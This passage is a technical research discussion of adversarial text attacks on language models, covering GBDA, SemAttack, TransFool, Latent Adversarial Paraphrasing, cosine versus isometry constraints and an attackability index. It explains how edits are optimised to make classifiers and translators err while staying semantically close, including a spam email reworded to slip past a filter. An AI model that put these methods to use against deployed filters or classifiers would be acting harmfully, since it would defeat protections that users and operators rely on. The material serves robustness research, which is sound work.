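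The fluency penalty does not protect meaning either. Without the penalty, GBDA's edit of a news item about Turkey joining the European Union contained nonsense such as "accessrage negotiations with Turkey". With it, the text read better but described talks with Barcelona. Readers shown an original and an edited business review for up to ten seconds picked out GBDA's edits 76% of the time and BAE's 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

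### Moving the embedding and returning to a token

SemAttack, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *SemAttack*, adds a perturbation e* directly to the target model's embeddings and minimises

L(e*) = ‖e*‖ + c × attack loss

SemAttack's attack loss is the same as GBDA's apart from a constant. The first term of its objective measures how far the embeddings have moved, and c sets the trade-off between limiting that movement and causing an error. SemAttack protects meaning with a hard constraint: after each step, it replaces each moved embedding with the nearest token from a short list of candidates for that word. The objective contains neither a cosine term nor a fluency penalty.

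The candidates include misspellings, synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and neighbours in BERT's embedding space. To find the neighbours, Wang and colleagues collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each common word and computed the word's BERT embedding in each sentence, which separates its different senses. For example, the neighbours of "experienced" include "encountered" for the verb and "skilled" for the adjective. In a review complaining that a shop needed "experienced sales rep", replacing "experienced" with "skilled" moved BERT's rating from the most negative to the most positive.

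With all three kinds of candidate, SemAttack caused errors on 97.6% of business reviews while changing 4.3% of the words. Its lists averaged about 12 candidates, whereas BERT-Attack used 48. When people chose between the correct label and the wrong label the attack targeted, they were right for 93.9% of edited reviews and 95.6% of originals. This is good evidence that the edits preserved sentiment, but the task did not test whether each sentence kept its full meaning.

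Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) put a cosine penalty into the objective itself. Their attack on translation systems, *TransFool*, minimises

L_adv + α L_sim + β L_LM, with α = 20 and β = 1.8

- L_adv is the average log probability that the target model gives to each token of the correct translation. Minimising it makes the correct translation less likely.
- L_sim = (1/k) Σᵢ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vᵢ′)) is the average cosine distance between each of the k original tokens and the token now in its place.
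- L_LM is the average negative log probability of the edited sentence under a language model, as in GBDA's fluency penalty.

The vectors v come from a language model, because a translation system's own embeddings are worse at placing similar words together. Sadrizadeh and colleagues trained a layer that converts one kind of embedding to the other, so the gradient can pass through the conversion. The average USE similarity was 0.85 with the language model's embeddings and 0.78 with the translation system's own, at about the same success rate.

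### Why most tokens stay the same

TransFool should change only a few tokens, so most of the cosine distances rᵢ = 1 − cos(vᵢ, vᵢ′) should be zero. Sadrizadeh and colleagues use the sum of these distances because the more direct measure, the number of non-zero distances, changes in whole-number steps and has no useful gradient. Since no distance is negative, the sum is the L1 norm of the list, a standard substitute for this count.

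The advantage of the L1 sum over a sum of squared distances is that it doesn't favour small changes to many tokens. One token at a distance of 0.5 and five tokens at 0.1 each have the same L1 sum, 0.5, but their sums of squares are 0.25 and 0.05, so a squared penalty would favour the five small changes.

TransFool adjusts embeddings, whereas that argument applies to adjusting the distances directly. For a small angle θ in radians, the cosine distance 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so it is almost flat near zero. Turning one token's embedding by 60° adds 0.5 to the penalty, but turning ten embeddings by 6° each adds only 0.055 in total. As long as the embeddings are free to move, the penalty is therefore smaller when the change is spread over many tokens, and the L1 sum cannot by itself keep any token's embedding exactly fixed.

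Projecting the embeddings back onto real tokens limits how many tokens change. According to Sadrizadeh and colleagues, the gradient step alters all the tokens, and the projection step then restores most of the originals. An embedding that has turned by 6° is usually still closest to its original token. Once only real tokens remain, the L1 argument works better, because every replacement adds to the sum at least the distance from the original token to the nearest other token. If that distance is 0.3, two replacements add at least 0.6.

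Against an English–French system, TransFool changed 13.9% of tokens and succeeded on 69% of sentences, with an average USE similarity of 0.85. An attack succeeded if it at least halved the translation's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation. An attack by Michel and colleagues that swaps words for their neighbours succeeded on 37% of sentences, with an average similarity of 0.82.

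In the paper's example, TransFool replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec" in a sentence beginning "The most eager is Oregon". The French translation then left out "The most eager is", which is a translation error. But the edit also changed the sentence's meaning, and even a perfect translation of it would score lower on BLEU because the reference still mentions Oregon. To separate the two effects, Sadrizadeh and colleagues translated the French back into English and compared the result with the input sentence. On a learned similarity scale, the average was 0.81 for original sentences and 0.73 for edited ones. The attack therefore makes translation worse, but by much less than the fall in BLEU suggests.

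### Fixed weights and Lagrange multipliers

A fixed penalty weight sets a price for lost similarity but no limit on it. The attack will accept a large loss on any text where the gain is large enough. Suppose a is the size of a change, the attack gains b × a from it, and the change lowers similarity by a². With a penalty weight λ, the attack minimises

−ba + λa²

and the best choice is a = b/(2λ). With λ = 10, a text with b = 2 loses 0.01 of similarity, while a more vulnerable text with b = 8 loses 0.16. The same weight leaves one text at 0.99 and the other at 0.84.

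A very large weight can make a penalty act like a hard constraint when the possible gain has a maximum, as it did in the reward that Sharma and colleagues used. The gain in TransFool's objective has no maximum, because the log probability of the correct translation can fall without limit. The similarity penalty, however, cannot exceed 40, because cosine distance is at most 2 and its weight, α, is 20.

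A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that the method adjusts during optimisation. The designer sets a limit, say a similarity loss of at most 0.04. The method then alternates between improving the edit with the current weight and updating the weight, raising it if the loss is above the limit and lowering it if the loss is below. In the example above, the weight would settle at 5 for the first text and 20 for the second, and both would lose exactly 0.04. If a text never comes near the limit, its weight falls towards zero.

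This gives the designer a setting with a clear meaning and gives each text the weight it needs. It takes extra computation, and with neural networks the process is not guaranteed to converge. If the method stops early, the edit may still violate the limit.

### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, use a multiplier to train language models to respond equally well to different wordings of a request. Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), alters the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass between its layers, instead of rewording the text. It treats the result as a "continuous paraphrase".

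The idea came from an experiment with Llama-2-13b-chat on 100 requests, each with ten paraphrases. Fu and Barez took the hidden state of the last token at layer 20 of 40 and measured the Euclidean distances between these states. The paraphrase with the worst answer was further from the original than two paraphrases were from each other on average, but this may be because the original lies apart from all its paraphrases. The distance to the worst paraphrase had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop in answer quality, so distance is a weak guide to which wordings lead to worse answers.

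LAP has an inner loop that finds a perturbation and an outer loop that trains the model to cope with it. The inner loop adds a vector δ to the hidden states and makes it as large as possible, subject to a limit:

maximise ‖δ‖, subject to |J_δ − J₀| ≤ ε

J₀ is the language-modelling loss on a good reference answer, a measure of how improbable the model finds that answer given the request. J_δ is the same loss after the perturbation. The inner loop turns this into a single objective to minimise,

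−‖δ‖ + λ(|J_δ − J₀| − ε)

and alternates between two updates:

1. Keep λ fixed and move δ a small step down the gradient.
2. Keep δ fixed and change the multiplier: log λ ← log λ + αλ(J_δ − J₀ − ε), where α is a step size.

Suppose J₀ is 1.50 and ε is 0.05. If the perturbation raises the loss to 1.70, the change exceeds the limit by 0.15 and λ goes up. If the loss rises only to 1.52, the change is within the limit and λ goes down. The second update leaves out the absolute value, so λ also goes down if the loss drops to 1.30, although that change breaks the stated limit.

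The outer loop then fixes δ and trains the model's parameters to lower J_δ. LAP mixes this with ordinary fine-tuning on unperturbed requests.

Fu and Barez evaluated the trained models by win rate, which is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred a model's answer to GPT-4's. The table gives win rates in per cent for the original, best and worst wordings, and on average. The Llama-2 results cover only 40 requests.

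| Model | Training | Original | Best | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | Ordinary | 15.06 | 47.24 | 1.44 | 15.39 |
| Llama-3-8b | LAP | 12.56 | 49.79 | 1.99 | 15.48 |
| Mistral-7b | Ordinary | 7.85 | 43.62 | 0.01 | 12.62 |
| Mistral-7b | LAP | 11.05 | 41.93 | 1.59 | 14.05 |
| Llama-2-13b | Ordinary | 12.47 | 37.03 | 0.04 | 13.24 |
| Llama-2-13b | LAP | 13.31 | 37.08 | 4.01 | 14.08 |

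LAP raised the worst-case win rate on all three models, by about half a point to four points. On Llama-3-8b, the average win rate barely changed, and the win rate for the original wording fell by 2.5 points. An alternative method, which trains a model to answer paraphrases consistently, reached a worst-case rate of 3.09% on the same model, but its average was lower, at 11.64%. After a further round of training on preferences between pairs of answers, LAP's advantage in average win rate on Llama-3-8b was larger, at 31.5% against 24.6%, but the worst-case rates were still close, at 5.1% and 4.8%.

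In a separate test on Llama-3-8b, removing the limit on the loss lowered the worst-case win rate from 4.98% to 1.56%, so the limit seems to help. But the table's figure for the same method, model and benchmark is 1.99%, not 4.98%, and that difference is larger than LAP's gain over ordinary training. Effects of this size are hard to trust with only 100 requests.

### Is a small rise in loss evidence of kept meaning?

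Fu and Barez justify the limit with the intuition that a paraphrase generally does not raise a model's loss by much. That may be true, but LAP relies on the converse, that a perturbation which barely raises the loss is a paraphrase. There are several reasons to doubt the converse.

Different requests can have the same answer. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 1924 Summer Olympics?" both call for "Paris", so a perturbation that turned one question into the other could leave the loss on "Paris" almost unchanged. At best, a limit on the change in loss shows that the reference answer is still about as likely as before, which is closer to keeping the correct label than to keeping the meaning.

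An average can also hide a large local change. Language-modelling loss is usually averaged over the tokens of the answer, so in a 200-token answer, a rise of 0.05 in the average allows a total rise of 10. If all of that fell on one token, its probability would drop from 0.9 to about 0.00004. If that token is a dose or a "not", the model's most likely answer is now very different.

The limit may also exclude the paraphrases that matter most, those that keep the meaning but make the model answer badly. LAP is meant to protect against these, but they will often make a good reference answer less likely and so raise the loss. A tight limit therefore rules out hidden states that have this effect and leaves those the model already handles well.

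Finally, the inner loop does not always bring the loss within its limit. Fu and Barez tried limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and the size of the perturbation grew steadily under all three. With the tightest limit, the multiplier kept rising. Under the update rule, the multiplier rises only while the loss is above its limit, so many of those perturbations probably still violated it.

Limiting the rise in loss therefore helps keep training stable, and the test without the limit supports this. But a small rise is weak evidence that the perturbed request has kept its meaning. A better test would be to have the model restate the perturbed request in words and check whether the restatement matches the original.

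### A spam filter with a cosine limit

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, also train a model against an adversary that works with vectors, but they limit the cosine directly. They describe spam filtering as a game with two levels. At the upper level, a learner chooses the weights w of a simple classifier. At the lower level, a spammer sees the classifier and changes the embeddings X of some emails to get past it. In symbols, the learner solves

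min over w of max over X in S(w) of F(w, X)

F is the learner's loss. S(w) is the set of the spammer's best responses, subject to cos(Xᵢ, Xᵢ⁰) ≥ δ for every email i, where Xᵢ⁰ is the original embedding and δ is now the similarity threshold. The model is "pessimistic" because the learner assumes that, among equally good responses, the spammer will choose the one that gives the learner the highest loss.

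The spammer's original email reads "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". Rewording it as "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it" gives a cosine similarity of 0.992 to the original and a loss of 0.869, where lower is better for the spammer. A string of random letters has a similarity of only 0.735, but its loss is 0.443. Without a limit on similarity, the spammer would choose the random letters, which would not persuade anyone to click. A similarity threshold of 0.9 rules them out and allows the rewording.

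Benfield and colleagues write that the reworded email evades the filter. By their formula, though, a loss of 0.869 means the filter still gives it a 58% probability of being spam, so it would get through only if the filter's cut-off were higher than that. The example also tests the threshold only against gibberish, which is much easier to exclude than a fluent email with a different message.

In experiments on emails from 1993 to 2006 and on Amazon reviews, Benfield and colleagues trained classifiers on the oldest 2,000 texts and tested them on later years. The classifiers trained with a cosine limit beat an ordinary one in every test year, though this comparison somewhat overstates the advantage because it uses the best settings for each year. The gain over a version with no limit was small, but results varied much less across 100 random starting points. Of the thresholds 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999,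 the loosest (0.9) gave the worst median performance.

### Is the set of allowed edits convex?

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Optimisation is much easier when the set and the objective are both convex, because an attack that can find no improvement nearby has then found the best answer overall. Benfield and colleagues state that a cosine limit gives a non-convex set, and they use a method that does not need convexity.

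The proof works only for negative thresholds. For example, if the original embedding is (1, 0) and the threshold is −0.5, any angle up to 120° is allowed. Vectors at +110° and −110° are therefore both allowed, but their midpoint lies at 180°, which is not.

With a positive threshold, the allowed vectors form a cone around the original, and this cone is convex. Suppose u and v both satisfy the limit, so that u · x⁰ ≥ δ‖u‖‖x⁰‖, and likewise for v. Adding the two inequalities gives

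(u + v) · x⁰ ≥ δ(‖u‖ + ‖v‖)‖x⁰‖ ≥ δ‖u + v‖‖x⁰‖

The last step holds because δ is positive and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths. The midpoint of u and v has the same direction as u + v, so it also satisfies the limit, and the same argument with unequal weights covers the rest of the segment between u and v. The experiments used only positive thresholds.

The set is no longer convex once the vectors have to represent texts. Many encoders produce embeddings of length 1, which lie on the surface of a sphere, and a straight line between two points on the surface passes through the inside. More importantly, real emails correspond to separate points, so the point halfway between the embeddings of two emails usually doesn't correspond to any email.

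The cone also lets the spammer change an embedding's length freely. Making a vector ten times as long leaves its cosine unchanged but multiplies the classifier's raw score by ten. The model can therefore train against embeddings that satisfy the similarity limit but don't correspond to any email a person could write.

### What returning to tokens does to the constraint

A moved embedding may satisfy the similarity limit even when the token that replaces it does not. Suppose the original token lies at 0°, the next token lies at 30°, and the threshold is a cosine of 0.9, which allows 25.8°. The optimiser might turn the embedding 25° towards the second token, which is within the limit. The second token is then the nearest, but its cosine with the original is 0.866, which breaks the limit. If the optimiser turns the embedding by only 10°, the nearest token is still the original, so the limit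 holds but the text doesn't change. In general, if the embedding has turned by an angle A and the nearest token is at an angle B from the turned embedding, that token can be as much as A + B from the original.

GBDA has a similar problem with blends. If two tokens have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, a blend of 80% of the first and 20% of the second has a cosine of 0.97 to the first. But a sampled text contains one token or the other, so its cosine is 1 80% of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.8. A low temperature reduces this gap by making the blends in training more like single tokens.

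The attacks return to tokens in different ways. SemAttack allows only tokens from its candidate lists, so its edits always satisfy the hard constraint, and their quality depends on the lists. TransFool checks the translation again for each new sentence it reaches but sets no minimum similarity for that sentence. Guo and colleagues point out that GBDA could reject unnatural samples at this stage, but they checked only whether the target model made an error. A similarity threshold on the finished text would be easy to add to TransFool or GBDA and would lower the attack's raw success rate.

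The tokens an attack produces can change when they are converted to text and split into tokens again. GBDA once produced the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the target model splits that word into "juic" and "y", so it receives different embeddings from the ones the attack optimised. Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens. Like Sadrizadeh and colleagues, they calculated their results after converting the edits to text and retokenising them.

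## What does an isometry objective preserve that a cosine constraint does not?

A cosine constraint compares each embedding with its original but does not measure how the embeddings are positioned relative to one another. Suppose a review reads "The starter was good and the main course was excellent", and an attack replaces both "good" and "excellent" with "great". Each replacement is close in meaning to the original word, so both could pass a word-by-word test. But the review no longer shows that the writer preferred the main course. The distance between the two word vectors has also shrunk to zero, and an isometry objective penalises changes in distance like this one.

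### Keeping the distances between embeddings

An isometry is a map that leaves the distance between every pair of points unchanged. In Euclidean space, the only isometries are rotations, reflections, shifts and combinations of these.

An attack will rarely keep every distance exactly, so an isometry objective measures how much the distances have changed:

L_iso = Σ_{i<j} (‖vᵢ′ − vⱼ′‖ − ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖)²

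Here vᵢ and vᵢ′ are the embeddings of item i before and after the edit. The sum runs over all pairs of items.

A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a single item has no pairs and its isometry loss is always zero. The loss therefore does not constrain an attack that edits one sentence and represents it by one embedding. The attack would have to apply the loss to the embeddings of the sentence's tokens or to a batch of several sentences.

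When the attack compares distances between tokens, the effect of text length depends on whether it adds up the changes or averages them. Replacing one token affects 19 of the 190 pairs in a text of 20 tokens, and 199 of the 19,900 pairs in a text of 200. If the distances change by similar amounts, the sum penalizes the replacement about ten times as much in the longer text, while the average penalizes it about a tenth as much. The tokens before and after the edit must also match one to one, which suits word replacement but not a rewording that changes the number of tokens.

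### Three vectors in a plane

Take three vectors of length 1 at 0°, 30° and 90°. Two such vectors separated by an angle θ lie 2 sin(θ/2) apart, which gives the distances in the second column of the table. Now compare two changes:

- All three vectors rotate by 40°.
- The first vector turns by +20° and the second by −20°, while the third stays where it is.

| Pair | Distance before | After rotating all three | After moving the first two | Squared change in the last case |
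|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.174 | 0.118 |
| Second and third | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.286 | 0.082 |
| First and third | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.147 | 0.071 |

Rotating all three vectors gives an isometry loss of 0, but each rotated vector has a cosine similarity of 0.766 with its original, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject them all.

Moving the first two vectors has the opposite result. Each has a cosine of 0.940 with its original, so both would pass a threshold of 0.9. But the distance between them has fallen by two-thirds, and the isometry loss is about 0.27. The two have also swapped places, so the third vector's nearest neighbour is now the first instead of the second.

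A cosine term therefore catches movement that all the items share, and an isometry term catches movement relative to one another. An attack that wanted to limit both could minimise

attack loss + λ_cos Σᵢ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vᵢ′)) + λ_iso L_iso

with weights chosen as for any other penalty.

A cosine constraint also limits how much the distances between vectors can change. If every unit vector keeps a cosine of at least c with its original, none has moved further than √(2 − 2c), so by the triangle inequality the distance between any two of them can change by at most twice that amount. This limit is 0.28 for a threshold of 0.99 and 0.89 for a threshold of 0.9, so an isometry term adds most when the cosine threshold is loose. An isometry loss of zero puts no limit on the cosine, because the three vectors could all rotate by 180° and point the opposite way without changing the distances between them.

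An attack can prevent such shared movement by including texts that it does not edit. In the plane, a unit vector can move from 30° to 150° and keep a distance of 1 from a fixed vector at 90°. Adding a second fixed vector at 0° makes the loss rise, because the same move changes the distance to that vector from 0.518 to 1.932. In general, a unit vector is fully determined by its distances to as many fixed vectors as there are dimensions, provided that the fixed vectors are linearly independent. For the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, this would take 384 reference texts. An isometry loss of zero would then mean that the edited text's embedding had not moved, which is the same as a cosine of 1.

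### Evidence from translating and adapting embeddings

Most of the evidence on these losses comes from work that changes how a model embeds all texts. In an attack, the encoder stays the same and the texts change, so the results apply to attacks only by analogy.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained vec2vec, a network that translates embeddings from one encoder's space into another's. Someone who has stolen a database of embeddings might use it without knowing which encoder produced them. The training data doesn't include the same text embedded by both encoders, so the network has to rely on the shape of the two sets of embeddings. One of its training losses, vector space preservation, takes the dot product of each pair of embeddings in a batch and penalises the squared difference between its values before and after translation. For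 unit vectors, preserving every dot product is equivalent to preserving every distance.

The paper's formula compares each batch with translations of the other batch, which contains different texts. To preserve the relations among particular texts, the loss would have to compare each batch with its own translation, which may be what the authors intended.

Jha and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows results for translating embeddings from the encoder GTE to the encoder GTR. They ranked 8,192 candidate embeddings by similarity to each translation, so guessing would give the correct embedding an average rank of about 4,096.

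| Method | Average cosine with the correct embedding | Correct embedding ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vec2vec | 0.75 | 91% | 2.6 |
| Without vector space preservation | 0.58 | 0% | 4,197 |
| Without the loss for translating there and back | 0.50 | 0% | 3,941 |
| Without the loss for matching the two sets in a shared space | 0.49 | 0% | 3,897 |
| Optimal transport, an older matching method | 0.70 | 0% | 3,064 |

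Without the vector space preservation loss, the translations are no better than guesses. But removing either of the other losses has the same effect, so the result does not show that the pairwise term matters more than the other two. Training is also unstable. In a separate test with unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs succeeded within a fixed number of training rounds, so some of the failures in the table could be due to chance.

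The last row is more useful for comparing cosine with relative position. Optimal transport reaches an average cosine of 0.70, close to vec2vec's 0.75, but almost never ranks the correct embedding first. In translation from GTR to a third encoder, E5, both methods average 0.83, but vec2vec ranks the correct embedding first 84% of the time and optimal transport 0%. This is probably because optimal transport returns weighted averages of many candidates. Where embeddings are clustered, such an average has a fairly high cosine with all of them without being particularly close to the correct one.

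Ranking can also be accurate when cosine similarity is low. Untranslated GTE embeddings have an average cosine of only 0.68 with the E5 embeddings of the same texts, but the correct match still ranks first essentially every time.

A second experiment separates the effects of position and relative distance more cleanly. Byun (2026), in *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility*, considers a search system whose database contains embeddings from an old model. When a better model arrives, a small network called an adapter converts its query embeddings so that they work with the old database. The basic loss pulls each converted embedding towards the old model's embedding of the same item. Further losses preserve relations among the new model's embeddings:

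- The distance-wise loss adds up the absolute changes in 1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), over random pairs and over each item's 100 nearest neighbours.
- The angle-wise loss takes three items at a time and adds up the changes in the cosine of the angle at one of them.

If the adapter kept all straight-line distances exactly, it would also keep all angles, because a triangle's sides determine its angles. The second loss can still help, since training preserves the relations only approximately and only for a sample of items.

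The test was to find the right caption for an image, with CLIP as the old model and UniME as the new one. The basic loss alone put the right caption first for 63.4% of images. Adding only the distance-wise loss raised this to 72.7%, and adding only the angle-wise loss raised it to 72.4%. The full method, which also checks that a second adapter can recover each original embedding and gives more weight to difficult cases, reached 77.8%, but only 71.7% without the distance-wise loss. On a broader set of 36 tasks, removing the angle-wise loss reduced performance more than removing the distance-wise loss.

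Byun also removed the basic loss and kept only the preservation losses, and performance dropped to almost zero. Like the three rotated vectors, the converted embeddings could keep their relations to one another and still be in the wrong place relative to the old database.

Shared movement does not harm a search when it affects both the queries and the database embeddings. Byun converted both in an upgrade from a different old model, E5-V. With the full method, the search found the right caption for 86.3% of images, almost the same as the new model's 86.5% without any conversion. With the basic loss alone, it found the right caption for 76.9%.

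### Correlation as a measure of distortion

In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared a cosine loss on single texts with a loss on pairs. They studied image generators whose developers had retrained the text encoder to prevent sexual images. One existing method, DES, tries to keep the retraining from affecting harmless prompts by maximising the cosine between each prompt's old and new embeddings. The images still became less faithful to the prompts. The score on TIFA, which uses questions to check whether an image shows the right objects, numbers and colours, fell from 76.3 to 71.6.

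Yousaf and colleagues added a loss that keeps the pattern of similarities among neighbouring prompts. For each prompt, it takes the 15 nearest neighbours under the original encoder and compares their cosines before and after retraining:

L = 1 − correlation(old cosines, new cosines)

Adding this loss raised the TIFA score to 76.0, nearly the original level. The tested version shifts the new embeddings towards the unwanted concept before applying the loss, so that the loss does not bring the concept back. This increase is the most direct evidence that a cosine term on each text can miss changes that matter, although the experiment measured image quality.

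Correlation is more lenient than the isometry loss. If all the distances halved, the correlation would still be 1, but the isometry loss would increase. Yousaf and colleagues therefore used a separate loss to stop the embeddings from bunching together, which penalises any fall in their average squared distance from the mean. On its own, this loss raised the TIFA score to 74.5, and the two losses together gave 75.4.

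A rank correlation is more lenient still, because it depends only on the order of the distances. In the three-vector example, moving the first two vectors gives an ordinary correlation of 0.83 between the old and new distances. The rank correlation is 0.5, because the two larger distances have swapped order. Rotating all three vectors gives 1 on both measures.

Yousaf and colleagues also measured distortion by neighbour overlap. They listed each prompt's five nearest neighbours before and after retraining, then divided the number of prompts on both lists by the number on at least one. If four of the five stay the same, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. Across prompt categories under DES, overlap had a correlation of −0.90 with the drop in TIFA score. Prompts about food had low overlap and lost 13 TIFA points. The correlation is based on a handful of categories and one method, so it doesn't establish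 that losing neighbours caused the errors.

### Earlier work on images and text

Isometry was first used against adversarial examples as a defence. In *Isometric Representations in Neural Networks Improve Robustness*, Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2022) trained image classifiers with what they called locally isometric layers. They added a term to the usual classification loss that penalises squared changes, from input to output, in the distance between two images of the same class. The classifier can therefore separate different classes while preserving distances within each class. If each training step uses only one image, there are no pairs to compare and the term is zero.

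An isometry cannot magnify a change, so if an attack moves an input by 0.01, an isometric layer moves its output by 0.01 as well. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, classifiers became more robust to two standard gradient attacks as the weight on the isometry term increased. But their accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 97.0% without the term to 95.9% at a weight of 1 and 88.2% at a weight of 10. These results are only for images. A text version would first need a way to measure the distance between inputs, and that distance would itself come from an encoder.

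Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decision Boundaries*, attacked the distances between embeddings instead of preserving them. They targeted systems that decide whether two images match, for example whether the same person made two marks on ballots. The attack pushes the embeddings of matching pairs apart and pulls those of non-matching pairs together. With small changes to pixels, it cut one system's accuracy from 95.4% to 38.6%. The experiments again did not include text.

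Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) tested a geometric attack on images and text in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*. They assumed that realistic inputs lie on a manifold, a curved surface of fewer dimensions within the embedding space. Their attack learns this surface, moves an input's embedding a short way along it and decodes the result into a new image or sentence. It limits how far each embedding moves but has no term for the distances between pairs of embeddings.

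In a small study, participants judged 97% to 100% of the edited images similar to the originals. For sentences, the figure was 60.4%, based on 20 pairs. One edit changed "A football player sleeps" to "A football player sits", and another changed "a back alley" to "a ladder alley". The first edited sentence is good English, so it lies on any reasonable surface of realistic sentences, but it describes a different event. Keeping an edited sentence on that surface therefore makes it plausible but does not ensure that it keeps its original meaning.

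No published attack on text appears to use an explicit isometry term. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the geometry of the target model's decision boundary, the line between one label and another. SemAttack, by Wang and colleagues, limits the size of the perturbation. *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (2025) attacks models that answer questions about images. Its text attack lowers the cosine similarity between the question and the correct answer, and penalizes poor fluency and a low BERTScore against the original question.

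Changing the encoder is another way to improve on cosine constraints. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) traces the loss of meaning to the similarity measure and proposes a sentence encoder trained with supervision. With this encoder, the "real" success rate was 1.2 to 5.1 times as high as with the encoders that attacks normally use. No comparable figure exists for an isometry term, so the case for adding one to a text attack relies on the geometry and on results from other tasks. A direct test would run an attack such as TransFool with and without the term, at the same raw success rate, and ask readers which edits kept the meaning.

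### Does preserved geometry mean preserved meaning?

Embeddings that keep their relative positions also keep some information about their texts. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of company emails with vec2vec, then used another method to turn the translations back into text. An AI judge, asked only whether any information about the original email had leaked, found that it had in up to 80% of the reconstructions for the best pairs of encoders. An email beginning "The following expense report is ready for approval" was reconstructed as something about an "upcoming expense statement". This kept the topic but lost the message, though the loss may be partly due to the reconstruction method.

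An edit can also change the meaning while moving several word vectors together. In many sets of word vectors, the step from "Paris" to "Rome" is similar to the step from "France" to "Italy". Changing "Paris belongs to France" to "Rome belongs to Italy" shifts both vectors in a similar way, so the distance between them hardly changes. A cosine term on each word is more likely than an isometry objective to detect this edit, because each vector has moved away from its original.

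Neither a cosine constraint nor an isometry objective helps much when two words of opposite meaning have nearly the same vector. Suppose the unit vectors of two antonyms have a cosine of 0.95, which puts them 0.316 apart. Swapping one for the other can change the distance to any other word by at most 0.316, and usually by much less. In GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "east" are "west", "north" and "south", so an attack could replace "east" with "west" and change both the cosine and the distances very little.

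Results from counter-fitting are direct evidence that preserving geometry is not the same as preserving meaning. When Mrkšić and colleagues used this method to change the distances between GloVe word vectors, the correlation with human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Pushing apart the antonyms listed in WordNet alone raised it to 0.52.

The neighbour penalty in counter-fitting is also called vector space preservation, and Jha and colleagues cite it as a source for theirs. But it applies only to pairs of words that started within a cosine distance of 0.2 of each other, and only when they move apart. A full isometry loss on the original GloVe vectors would penalise words for moving either closer together or further apart, including the changes that brought the vectors more in line with human judgement.

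## How far can the target model be moved while the similarity model sees little change?

Cosine and isometry constraints apply to the proxy model's embeddings, but the attacker's gain depends on the target model, which may respond much more strongly to the same edit. For very small changes, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate how much more strongly the target can respond in the worst case. They call the result, a single number for each text, the attackability index.

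### Measuring one change with two models

The analysis starts with a text x and a budget η, the maximum distance the proxy's embedding may move. The worst case is the edit within that budget that moves the target's embedding furthest. Because texts are discrete, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari replace the paraphrases near x with a smooth approximation, much as gradient-based attacks do. A vector u describes a small change to the text as a mixture of q basic changes, such as shifting a little probability from one token to another.

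Each model has a Jacobian at x, a matrix that converts a small change u into a movement of the embedding. With J_M for the target and J_P for the proxy, the two movements are approximately J_M u and J_P u, and their squared lengths are

‖J_M u‖² = uᵀAu, where A = J_MᵀJ_M

‖J_P u‖² = uᵀBu, where B = J_PᵀJ_P

A therefore gives the squared distance that a change moves the target's embedding, and B gives the squared distance that it moves the proxy's. Both matrices are q × q, even if one model's embeddings have 768 entries and the other's have 384.

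The attacker wants the largest uᵀAu with uᵀBu no greater than η². Doubling u quadruples both quantities, so only the direction of u affects their ratio, and the best direction is the one that reaches

λ* = max over u of (uᵀAu) / (uᵀBu)

This maximum, the attackability index, is the largest generalised eigenvalue λ* of A relative to B. A generalised eigenvector satisfies Au = λBu instead of the usual Au = λu, so λ measures how much A stretches a direction compared with how much B does. The target's embedding can move by at most η√λ*.

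### A worked example

In an example with two basic changes, A and B are the diagonal matrices diag(4, 1) and diag(0.25, 1). One unit of the first change moves the target's embedding by 2 and the proxy's by 0.5. One unit of the second moves both by 1. The budget is 0.1, which means a cosine of at least 0.995 for proxy embeddings of length 1.

| Direction | Step that uses the whole budget | Ratio | Movement of the target |
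|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 only | 0.2 | 16 | 0.40 |
| Change 2 only | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Half the squared budget on each | 0.141 and 0.071 | 8.5 | 0.29 |

The index is 16, so the target can move 0.1 × √16 = 0.4. A factor of 4 in the index comes from the target's sensitivity, and the other factor of 4 comes from the proxy's weak response to change 1. The index doesn't depend on the choice of units. If one unit of change 1 were half as large, both 4 and 0.25 would shrink to a quarter of their values, and their ratio would still be 16.

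### When the classifier changes its answer

A classifier's last step often computes a score w · e + b from the embedding e, and the sign of the score decides the label. If w has length 1, the size of the score is the margin, the distance from the embedding to the decision boundary. Only movement along w brings the embedding closer to that boundary. Per unit of budget, the largest possible movement along w is √Σ, where

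Σ = wᵀ J_M B⁻¹ J_Mᵀ w

In the linear approximation, the attacker can flip the label exactly when η√Σ is greater than the margin.

In the example, a classifier that uses only the first axis of the target's embedding has Σ = 16, so its label can flip if the margin is below 0.4. A classifier that uses only the second axis has Σ = 1, so its label can flip only if the margin is below 0.1. The embedding can move by 0.4 overall, but by at most 0.1 along the second axis. Σ never exceeds λ*, so the label of any classifier of this kind cannot flip if the margin is at least η√λ*.

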